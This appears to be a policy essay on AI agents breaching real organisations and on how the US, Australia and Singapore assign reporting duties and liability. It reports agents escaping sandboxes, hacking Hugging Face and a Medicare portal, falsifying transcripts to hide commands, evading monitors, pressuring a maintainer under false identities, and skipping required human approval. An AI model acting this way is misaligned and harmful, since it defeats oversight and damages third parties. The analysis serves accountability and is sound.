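The investigators had too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed errors in its analysis but no lies, and they aren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

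Some agents had also learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always in small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. These two statements are hard to reconcile, though they may refer to different records. The conflict matters because investigators usually start with the log.

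Before it published these findings, METR had called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder. METR was there at OpenAI's invitation, which OpenAI could withdraw, whereas Knight Capital needed the consent of the SEC's staff to dismiss its independent consultant.

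### Pauses and restarts

OpenAI has stopped and resumed work several times since July. Heath (2026) reported the August pause and a shift of resources towards safety in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) gives the length of that pause and the date the largest run resumed.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed | Stated test or reason |
|---|---|---|
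| Cybersecurity evaluations, early July | 7 July | Block the known route and rebuild Artifactory |
| Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, August | After two weeks | Strengthen research security and test it with attacks |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August | Gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| Training and internal use of the most capable models, September | 1 October | Repair weaknesses found by test attacks; improve monitoring and shutdown |
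| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No restart announced when the news broke | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, advises the company's leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. That committee is the closest equivalent to the stock exchanges' appeal panel, but neither Hugging Face nor anyone else at risk chose any of its members. In its published accounts, OpenAI mentions no outsider with the power to object.

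The stated tests are also vague. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it would not resume its largest run until it had "more evidence of alignment", meaning evidence that the model acts as its developers intend. It resumed the run two days later. The evidence may have been good, but OpenAI had not published a threshold beforehand that outsiders could check it against.

OpenAI paused training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environment, and they escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it restarted, and that OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their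 activity" from its monitors. This is a lower standard than finding no route at all, because a capable agent might still get out with effort, and OpenAI would rely on its monitors to detect it.

The monitors' reliability is therefore crucial. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them that it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training resumed and too late for public criticism to affect the decision.

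OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the clearest case of a developer acting on a test result against its own commercial interest. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes the failure as one of exceeding authorised scope, as in July. The tests were also internal, and another company might have released the model with a warning.

Developers have promised to give outsiders more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside experts work inside it as embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. On 29 September, six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. It calls for internal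 controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

Embedded evaluators could solve one of METR's problems, since they would already be working inside the developer when something went wrong. But the accord is voluntary, and finding a weak safeguard doesn't give an auditor the power to keep a run paused. Their influence will depend largely on whether they may publish objections without the developer's approval.

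### When a contractor runs the test

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. Anthropic reviewed its evaluations only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to, which suggests that nobody had been looking for such breaches before.

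Meta and Google have also disclosed incidents during evaluations. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its contractor Irregular, which tests the security of AI models. According to Dubach, OpenAI has had incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and described them as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

In OpenAI's July test, the agents had to defeat a deliberately built barrier. In a misconfigured test, the barrier is missing or has a hole, so an agent told to attack a practice target may reach a real company without defeating anything. Misconfiguration is easier to prevent, by checking before the test that the environment is closed.

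Whoever configures the environment is best placed to make that check. If Irregular set up the network, as Meta's explanation implies, it controlled where the agents could go and probably knew the test better than Meta did. But the developer supplies the model, decides which safeguards to remove and knows from earlier runs whether the model tends to look for ways out. The contractor can't take precautions against that tendency unless the developer discloses it.

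Responsibility could be divided as it is under the US Market Access Rule, which makes a broker responsible even for controls bought from a supplier. Meta would then be liable to the injured company, and could recover some of the money from Irregular if their contract allowed it. Otherwise, the injured company would have to work out who had configured a network it has never seen. The developer is also likely to be richer than the contractor. This arrangement might give the contractor too little reason to be careful, but the developer can correct that in the contract.

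The people who wrote the test, ExploitGym, have a weaker connection to the damage. They estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into as intended, and METR thinks these impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. But ExploitGym's creators didn't choose OpenAI's network, its models or the length of its runs.

### What the injured companies received

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for the complete records of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) describes the request for the records as part of a call for "radical transparency".

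Delangue wanted the computing power to develop better defences against such attacks, not as compensation in the usual sense, and the figure was not an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. In early August he would say only that the two companies were having good talks, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview.

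Delangue gave two reasons for not suing. He thinks cooperation matters more than confrontation in AI at the moment, and his company, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for long lawsuits against the largest developers. A lack of resources is a problem for any system that relies on injured companies to sue, since many of them will be smaller than the developer. Delangue still called the attack a crime and said that existing law should hold companies responsible for such errors.

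It is unclear whether the breach was a crime. Laws against hacking usually require intent, and nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a real company. Delangue said on 21 July that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The Russian report found no information about a criminal investigation.

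Other companies and people were also affected. The agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also used other people's passwords that were already exposed on the internet. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but it may have had no relationship with Modal's customer, which would make that customer entirely a third party.

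OpenAI's wider review has since led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A notice helps the recipient change passwords and look for damage, but doesn't cover the cost of that work. Some recipients may have learned of the activity only because OpenAI told them, so they could not have claimed anything without the notice.

A lawsuit over the hack asks a court to prevent OpenAI's agents from hacking again and argues that the company "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 30 September). OpenAI says the case has no merit. Such an order would be the first outside control over the restarts, though a judge would need a way to know whether OpenAI had complied.

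Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Neither inquiry is yet known to have produced findings, penalties or compensation.

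### Should the developer be in charge?

Once the developer knows what is happening, it can act faster than any outsider. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down the agents' message channels within hours. A regulator would first have had to learn about the systems involved, such as Artifactory. Hugging Face could lock the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from attacking anyone else. OpenAI also had the only transcripts showing which other companies the agents had reached.

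A developer that keeps control of the decision to pause may also be more open. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes, let METR read its models' reasoning and notified companies that might never have found out otherwise. If each disclosure led straight to an outside order, some developers would probably put less effort into looking for incidents.

The main argument against this arrangement is that OpenAI has a conflict of interest. It describes its response as having come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Those losses fall on OpenAI whenever it pauses, while part of the harm from not pausing falls on companies such as Hugging Face. OpenAI also decided what counted as an incident, which dates the investigators could examine and whether its own repairs were good enough. On 7 July it judged the repairs good enough, and the agents were back on the internet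 within about a day.

Speed, however, matters mainly when stopping a run. A person who finds an agent inside another company's systems shouldn't need a regulator's permission to switch it off. Restarting is rarely as urgent. A stock exchange officer has to rule within about half an hour because traders need to know whether they own their shares, but few people outside OpenAI would have suffered if training had resumed a week later than 1 October. There is a good case for letting the developer stop a run alone but requiring an outsider's agreement to restart it after a serious breach.

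The outsider would need time and knowledge. METR's team spent six days on site and still had to leave out most questions about safeguards. A long wait could also delay useful work, including safety tests. More seriously, a developer that can't restart without permission has a reason not to pause, or to describe a serious breach as minor. The requirement would therefore have to apply after events that the developer can't easily reclassify, such as an agent's entry into another organisation's systems, and the injured organisation would also need the right to report them.

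## The Australian Medicare portal: how a breach reached the government

On 19 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed its intruders and locked them out, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, learned of the Medicare break-in only when OpenAI wrote to it in September. No law required OpenAI to write, and the warning took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

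### Where the 92 days went

On 23 November, at a senator's request, Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, Information Age, reconstructs the events from these documents. The dates below are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

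| Event | Date | Time since the previous event | Whose delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Services Australia's security staff find the email | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35½ hours | Services Australia |
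| They begin testing whether the flaw is real | 14 September | About three days, including a weekend | Services Australia |
| They confirm the flaw | 15 September | One day | Services Australia |
| The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator know | About 19 September | About four days | The government |

OpenAI accounts for 83 of the 92 days. TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, gives 84, probably because it counts from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

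OpenAI's two delays had different causes. For up to 54 days, its security team had no record of the break-in, which it found only by going back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For at least the next 29 days, it had a record but warned no one in Australia. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI attributes this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". That may explain why a full account took a month, but Services Australia didn't need one to start looking for a security flaw in its server.

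The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in California in early September, about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the incident, but his company had a record of it.

The government's nine days are easier to follow. The email went to an address where the public can report security problems. Staff read it on a Friday afternoon but didn't begin testing the flaw until Monday. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report based on the BBC's coverage, the warning later went to the national cyber security centre, then to a minister and finally to the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese.

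Albanese complained to Altman about the delay and OpenAI's choice of a public inbox. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and wrote that it "should have handled our response better", according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks AI incidents.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI was testing how well an internal model could find information about Australia, including public spending on medicine. The model lacked the safeguards OpenAI normally puts on its public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare statistics portal. There it found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

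With this access, it retrieved public and non-public statistics. It also read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. Reports differ on how many other government systems it entered in June.

Services Australia set the limit that the agent broke. Its portal was supposed to restrict visitors to public statistics, but because of the flaw, the portal's software accepted the agent's commands. Only Services Australia could have allowed an exception, and nobody asked it. OpenAI had given this agent internet access for its task, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face case had to escape from a closed test.

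Services Australia's staff confirmed that the flaw existed. The claim that the agent took no patient records is also fairly credible, since ITPro reports that the portal holds no records about individuals. OpenAI has said publicly that the agent took no passwords, deleted nothing and left itself no way back in, but it bases those assurances on its own review. The Australian government investigated too but has not published its findings, so outsiders can't compare them with OpenAI's.

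OpenAI's review is useful evidence, but some agents in the Hugging Face incident had learned to falsify their transcripts. The portal's own logs would be a better check if the agent couldn't alter them. The TechRadar piece advises organisations to protect such logs and keep them for long enough. A website that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had none from 19 June left when OpenAI's email arrived.

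### Why nobody had to report it

Australian law already requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, as CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial* notes. Privacy law also requires organisations to report serious leaks of personal information they hold. Both duties fall on the organisation that suffers the breach. Lawmakers had little reason to require reports from the intruder, who would normally be a criminal and wouldn't comply.

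OpenAI was an unusual intruder because it had an office, a security team and a record of what its program had done. The law still let the company alone decide whether to disclose such an incident, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech IT magazine Computertrends.

The police didn't investigate either. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry into AI that this was because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which compiles other outlets' reports with the help of AI. Albanese had promised in September that the government would consider referring the matter to the police, and Marles thought it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law.

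HeadTopics also writes that the agent acted "without breaking any current law", but the police answer doesn't establish that, because the police hadn't examined the question. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but intent is the difficulty here, as in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI describes the break-in as unintentional. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese didn't answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law.

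In October, OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to the inquiry. The companies' support is probably sincere, since a company that discloses voluntarily looks worse than a rival that keeps quiet, and a legal duty would apply to both. But they have endorsed only the principle, and the burden on them would depend on the deadline, the kinds of incident covered and the penalty for failing to report.

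### What the review recommended and what ministers promised

On 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published the *Terms of Reference* for a "rapid review" of the incident. The review was to examine reporting requirements, the government's own escalation paths, AI companies' duty to cooperate, the adequacy of existing offences and penalties, and the security of government networks. The department worked with several agencies, including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cyber defence.

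The review produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November the government published them and accepted them all, but it withheld the report itself, a decision that Albanese suggested was due to national security. Ministers announced plans for new AI legislation the same day. The recommendations are often more cautious than the announcement:

| Subject | Recommendation | Ministers' announcement |
|---|---|---|
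| Reports from AI companies | "Consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit | The law will require rapid notification |
| Protection for companies that report | Explore options, including for reports of near misses | No commitment |
| Criminal law | Consider penalties for egregious breaches of regulation and a "failure to prevent" offence | The law must be brought up to date; no draft offence |
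| Reports within government | Clarify when agencies must report and escalate a problem | Accepted, with work under way |

The government accepted a recommendation to "consider" a reporting duty, which commits it only to considering one. Some news reports described the duty as already adopted. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) correctly notes that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date.

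The firmer promises came from ministers. Albanese announced a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties", and standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) has the details). Besides reporting incidents, these companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use;
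- identify and manage the serious risks of their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

None of these duties would require a developer to compensate the people or organisations its agents harm. Services Australia's analysts worked overnight to examine the flaw, and the plan includes no way to recover the cost of such work.

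The AI Safety Institute, a government body, would carry out the independent evaluations. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants such tests to examine how agents complete their tasks as well as whether they succeed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). The Medicare agent obtained health statistics, so a test that graded only its answers could have counted the break-in as a success. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the government would find people who can do this work.

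The law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) that the announcement contained no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding which models count as "frontier AI". The government describes these as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which gives little guidance to a company with a slightly older model.

Albanese said that national AI standards, due by the end of 2026, would set out how companies must notify the government. He plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, a date Information Age still reported on 1 December.

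### How quickly should a developer report?

The AI security company Manifold Security counted 59 incidents and found that the median time between an agent's first harmful action and public disclosure was 70 days. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports this figure and quotes Hal Lonas, chief technology officer of the identity-checking company Trulioo, who thinks 70 days "might as well be two years". The count leaves out incidents that never became public.

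A short reporting deadline would have helped Services Australia, but most of the 83-day delay would have remained. If the law had given OpenAI 72 hours from its record of 12 August, the warning would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The 54 days before the record would have been unchanged, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. To shorten that period, the law would have to require monitoring, which might fall under the proposed duty to maintain security controls. Without such a requirement, a strict deadline might even reward a company for not looking for breaches.

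Companies have reason to want more time before reporting, since an early report may be wrong. OpenAI also had a huge number of runs to search. Lonas himself thinks the right delay depends on the type of incident and on how long the company needs to fix its weaknesses. If a company announces a flaw before anyone has fixed it, criminals can use it too.

These reasons apply mainly to public announcements. The flaw was in Services Australia's server, where OpenAI couldn't repair it, so keeping quiet only left the server exposed for longer. Services Australia was working on repairs by 14 September, at least 33 days after OpenAI recorded the problem. Australia's minister for home affairs and cyber security, Tony Burke, claims that AI has cut the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours. Even if the true time is far longer than ten hours, a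 month is a long time to leave a known flaw unrepaired.

A sensible rule would therefore set separate deadlines. The developer would warn the affected organisation privately within a day or two, send a fuller report to the government later, and publish an account once the flaw was fixed. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, also favours telling users of affected software before the public. Private notice can still leave tension over timing. The tabled messages show that Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A government might also use the private period to delay an embarrassing announcement, so the government needs a deadline too.

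Short deadlines could also produce more reports than anyone can read. A developer that faces penalties for not reporting will report every harmless oddity, and the serious cases may get lost among them. The EU's AI Act makes short deadlines easier to meet by allowing an incomplete first report. The law could also reserve the shortest deadline for cases where an agent has entered another organisation's system, and let companies report near misses in batches.

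Near misses are worth recording. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs. In one of them, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the person in charge to accept it. The person refused, so there was no harm to report. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues for a standard record of such cases, covering the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects. Current disclosures are much less complete. Manifold found a full account of the root cause in only 24% of the incidents it examined.

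Companies will hesitate to send such details if a regulator can use them to fine the sender. The review models its solution on Australia's existing "limited use" protection, which restricts what authorities may do with information that a company gives them about a cyber incident. The company can then ask for help without giving a regulator evidence to use against it. According to HeadTopics, companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties. The protection should cover the report, but not the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a developer that had ignored months of warnings could escape any penalty by reporting the incident promptly.

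### The case for a staffed contact point

Services Australia has a security operations centre that works day and night, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports. Staff didn't find the email on the day it arrived. The centre's analysts were examining the flaw overnight on Monday, more than four days after the email arrived. Knight Capital's automatic warnings had similarly gone to the wrong place.

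The email's content may also have caused delay. OpenAI called the problem a "security vulnerability", so Services Australia's staff began by testing whether the flaw was real. An intrusion that has already happened calls for a different response, such as saving the logs and looking for other damage. The email did describe the intrusion, but a phone call or a form whose first question was whether anyone had got in would have made it harder to overlook.

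A staffed contact point would give developers one number to call at any hour. The person answering would need the authority to alert the affected agency's staff outside working hours and a way to verify callers, since anyone can write an email in OpenAI's name. They would also need a way to escalate reports beyond that agency. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of it for another four days. The recommendation to clarify agencies' reporting duties is aimed at this kind of delay.

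The Signals Directorate would be a better place for the contact point than the new regulator. A developer may hesitate to call the office that could fine it, especially before it knows how serious the incident is. The Directorate could also pass warnings to organisations that have no night staff of their own. At many smaller companies, a notice like the ones OpenAI has been sending could only go to a general inbox.

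Still, even an instant response in Canberra would have cut the 92 days only to 83. The contact point becomes more valuable as developers notice and report breaches faster. If OpenAI noticed an agent inside a hospital's network within an hour and emailed an inbox like the one at Services Australia, almost all of the delay would come from the receiving side.

It also wouldn't help an organisation find an intruding agent if the agent's developer hadn't noticed the intrusion. The Indian Express editorial *AI safety cannot be left to Silicon Valley* argues that the most alarming part of these incidents is that the governments involved failed to detect the agents on their own. Marles said that the unpublished review "makes clear that we have really good cybersecurity protections in place". That is hard to reconcile with an open flaw in a government server, or with a 2024 official audit that rated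 Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective" (Information Age, *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*). The review's more practical advice is for agencies to disconnect systems that don't need to be on the internet.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

The most disputed recommendation is the possible "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age reports that it would make a developer criminally liable if its model did harm and the developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Australia already has an offence of this kind for companies whose employees or agents bribe foreign officials. Prosecutors don't have to prove the company's directors knew about the bribe, and the company can defend itself by showing it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

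The main argument for extending the idea to AI is that hacking laws require a guilty mind, and nobody at OpenAI had one. Burke compared this to a shooter claiming not to have known the gun was loaded, and argued that companies shouldn't be able to use that excuse for a computer. Under the new offence, a court would ask what the company did to control the model.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, goes further and wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". In ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, the South African technology analyst Arthur Goldstuck also argues that only consequences such as prison will work.

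But the offence, as the review words it, applies to companies, which can't go to prison. Unless parliament made individual executives liable too, a conviction would normally lead to another fine. A conviction would carry more stigma than a regulator's penalty, and parliament could make the fine proportional to worldwide revenue. That would answer part of Walsh's objection, but not his demand that individuals be liable.

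Australia wants AI companies to build data centres there, and HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* suggests that the threat of prison for executives could deter them from investing. That objection is weaker against an offence that only companies can commit. A law that reached a case like OpenAI's would also have to cover harm to Australian systems, so a developer couldn't avoid it by building its data centre in another country. Keeping its products out of Australia might not help either, because the agent that entered the Medicare portal wasn't a product OpenAI was selling.

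The meaning of "reasonable steps" is a more serious problem. In the Medicare case, a prosecutor could ask why OpenAI sent a model without the usual safeguards onto the open internet, and why nobody noticed the break-in for weeks. OpenAI could answer that it needed to test the model's full ability and that this kind of behaviour was new in June. The same answer would be much weaker for an incident at the end of 2026, because developers had disclosed many similar ones by then. It is reasonable for the standard to rise with experience, but a company wouldn't know exactly what the law required until a court ruled. Parliament could reduce this uncertainty by letting companies rely on detailed safety standards as a defence.

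Parliament would also have to decide how much harm the offence should require. Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare incident minor and didn't directly answer whether it would have broken the proposed laws. A high threshold might exclude the case that prompted the offence, while a low one could make every stray test file a criminal matter and discourage companies from searching their old logs as OpenAI did. Parliament could leave minor intrusions to the regulator and reserve the criminal offence for serious damage or for companies that ignore repeated warnings.

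As worded, the offence also applies only to the company that develops the model. This suits the Medicare case, in which OpenAI did everything from training the model to running the test, but it works less well when a different company deploys the agent. Suppose the dental clinic's bookkeeping company gave its agent the password to every client's account, and the agent emptied the bakery's account. The developer could face prosecution even if it had tested the model carefully, while the bookkeeping company would fall outside the offence.

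## Singapore: tracing fault along the chain of suppliers

Australia's proposed offence would apply only to the company that develops a model, but officials and lawyers in Singapore have looked at everyone in the chain, from the developer to the person who types the instruction. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, has published two documents, neither of which created new law. The first, from January 2026, is a guide for companies that use agents, and the second, from May, is a paper on who should pay for damage that agents cause.

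### The framework for companies

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, launched IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in Davos on 22 January. A second edition followed in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework has four parts:

- **Limit the risks in advance.** The company decides which tasks suit an agent and restricts its tools, data and freedom to plan.
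- **Make people accountable.** It divides duties among its teams and suppliers, and chooses the points where a person must approve.
- **Use technical controls.** It tests the agent, introduces it gradually and monitors it.
- **Prepare the users.** It tells them what the agent can do and what they are responsible for, and trains them if necessary.

IMDA recommends giving an agent the least access it needs and enforcing the limits in software, not in the prompt. An agent that must not use a tool should be unable to call it. Jason Lemkin's code freeze at Replit would not have met this standard, because it existed only as text in a conversation. Each agent should also have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and users should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

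A person should approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent, and users may add thresholds, such as a purchase price. IMDA wants companies to track how often reviewers reject requests and how quickly they answer, because few rejections or very fast answers may mean nobody is reading the requests. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts is a warning sign by that measure. If the reviewer can't be reached, the system should refuse the action, as in Besanson's SARC design.

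In one of the framework's case studies, the software company Dayos sorts internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically check each step. An AI agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

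An organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for it even if other companies supplied the parts. IMDA advises the organisation to use contracts to settle duties on security, performance and data protection, and to ask suppliers for logs and narrowly limited access keys. If a supplier can't provide these, the organisation should look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

The framework is voluntary, but organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. A court could also treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does. At the launch, Teo thought it was "too early" to determine how to assign liability for an agent's mistakes, although consumer protection law would still apply, The Business Times reported in *Singapore unveils new framework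 to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. By October the government was considering stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026).

### A booking that turns into a break-in

IMDA brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company employees, including people from OpenAI, Google and Meta, to examine liability. The resulting paper, IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), covers civil claims, mainly under Singapore law. It leaves out criminal law, data protection law and insurance, and makes no policy recommendations.

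The group tested the law on an invented case. Alice uses Company Y's personal assistant, an agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing as a person would. She keeps her phone number and card details in a document stored with a cloud host, Z, and gives the agent a link to it. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask her before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. Y warns in its terms of use that the agent may take unexpected actions and that users are responsible for them.

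Alice tells the agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. Although Z has industry-standard security, the agent breaks into its servers to get the document. The break-in prolongs the outage and makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent classes the break-in as a high-impact action on which it would normally consult Alice, but it goes ahead because she is asleep and the class might soon be full.

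Similar incidents have been reported. The group heard about a real coding agent that needed approval from a company's head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way to release its change without him. In June, soon after the paper came out, OpenAI's agent failed to get data from one Australian health agency and broke into the Medicare statistics portal.

### The three questions of negligence

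Alice's contract with Y doesn't protect the people whose data leaked, because they are not parties to it. Their main option under the law the group examined is a negligence claim, which depends on three questions.

The first question is whether the defendant owed Z and the others a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether harm was foreseeable, whether the relationship between the two sides was close enough, and whether policy reasons weigh against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any company in the chain could foreseeably harm Z and the others. It was less sure about closeness. The model's developer may never have heard of Z, and if it owes Z a duty, it may owe one to the whole world. But these companies want millions of people to use their products, and they regularly fix security flaws. Some members argued that the more control a company has over an agent, the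 more it should consider possible victims.

Next, the claimants have to show a breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than it reasonably should have with the things it controlled.

Finally, the breach must have caused the loss, and the loss must be of a foreseeable type, though the exact way it happened need not be foreseeable. A company with a trading agent can foresee financial losses, so it may be liable even if the agent causes them in a way nobody expected, such as by stealing from other users' accounts. Alice's case is harder, because a cyberattack is very different from booking a class. The chief technology officer of GovTech, the government's technology agency, wrote in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* that "nobody could have predicted" the break-in. That is hard to argue now that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed real break-ins by their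 agents.

### Who could be liable?

**Company Y, which built the agent,** is probably the best company to sue. It chose the agent's tools and could decide which actions required approval. A claimant would ask whether Y had tested how often the agent ignored instructions or did something illegal, and whether it had built in an approval step that the agent couldn't skip. If the only instruction to ask for approval was in Alice's prompt, Y did not follow the advice in IMDA's framework. Y could reply that software can easily recognise a purchase, but not a break-in made up of ordinary clicks and typed commands. Its disclaimer might also narrow its duty of care, though there is little reason for it to count against strangers who never saw it.

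**The model developer** has the most influence over whether the agent follows instructions. The group thought it could reasonably be required to train the model to do so, block illegal actions and warn companies like Y about remaining weaknesses. A claim against the developer would be strongest if its own tests had shown that the model often acted without asking and it hadn't told Y. Without such evidence, the claim is weak because the developer is far removed from the victims, it is hard to say how much training or testing would have been enough, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

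**The tool provider** supplied the software that carries out the model's clicks, and the software worked correctly. A claim against the provider would need another basis, for example that the agent went through a website known to be harmful, which the provider could have blocked.

The example has no business **deployer**. The group considered treating Alice as the deployer, since she set the agent's goals and limits, but decided that she was a user. If her employer had provided the assistant so that staff could book training courses, the employer would have chosen the task, the agent's access and the approval procedure, and the group would expect it to guard against the risks of that use. Carelessness would be easier to show than with the developer, but the employer could also argue that it had no connection with the strangers who stored files with Z.

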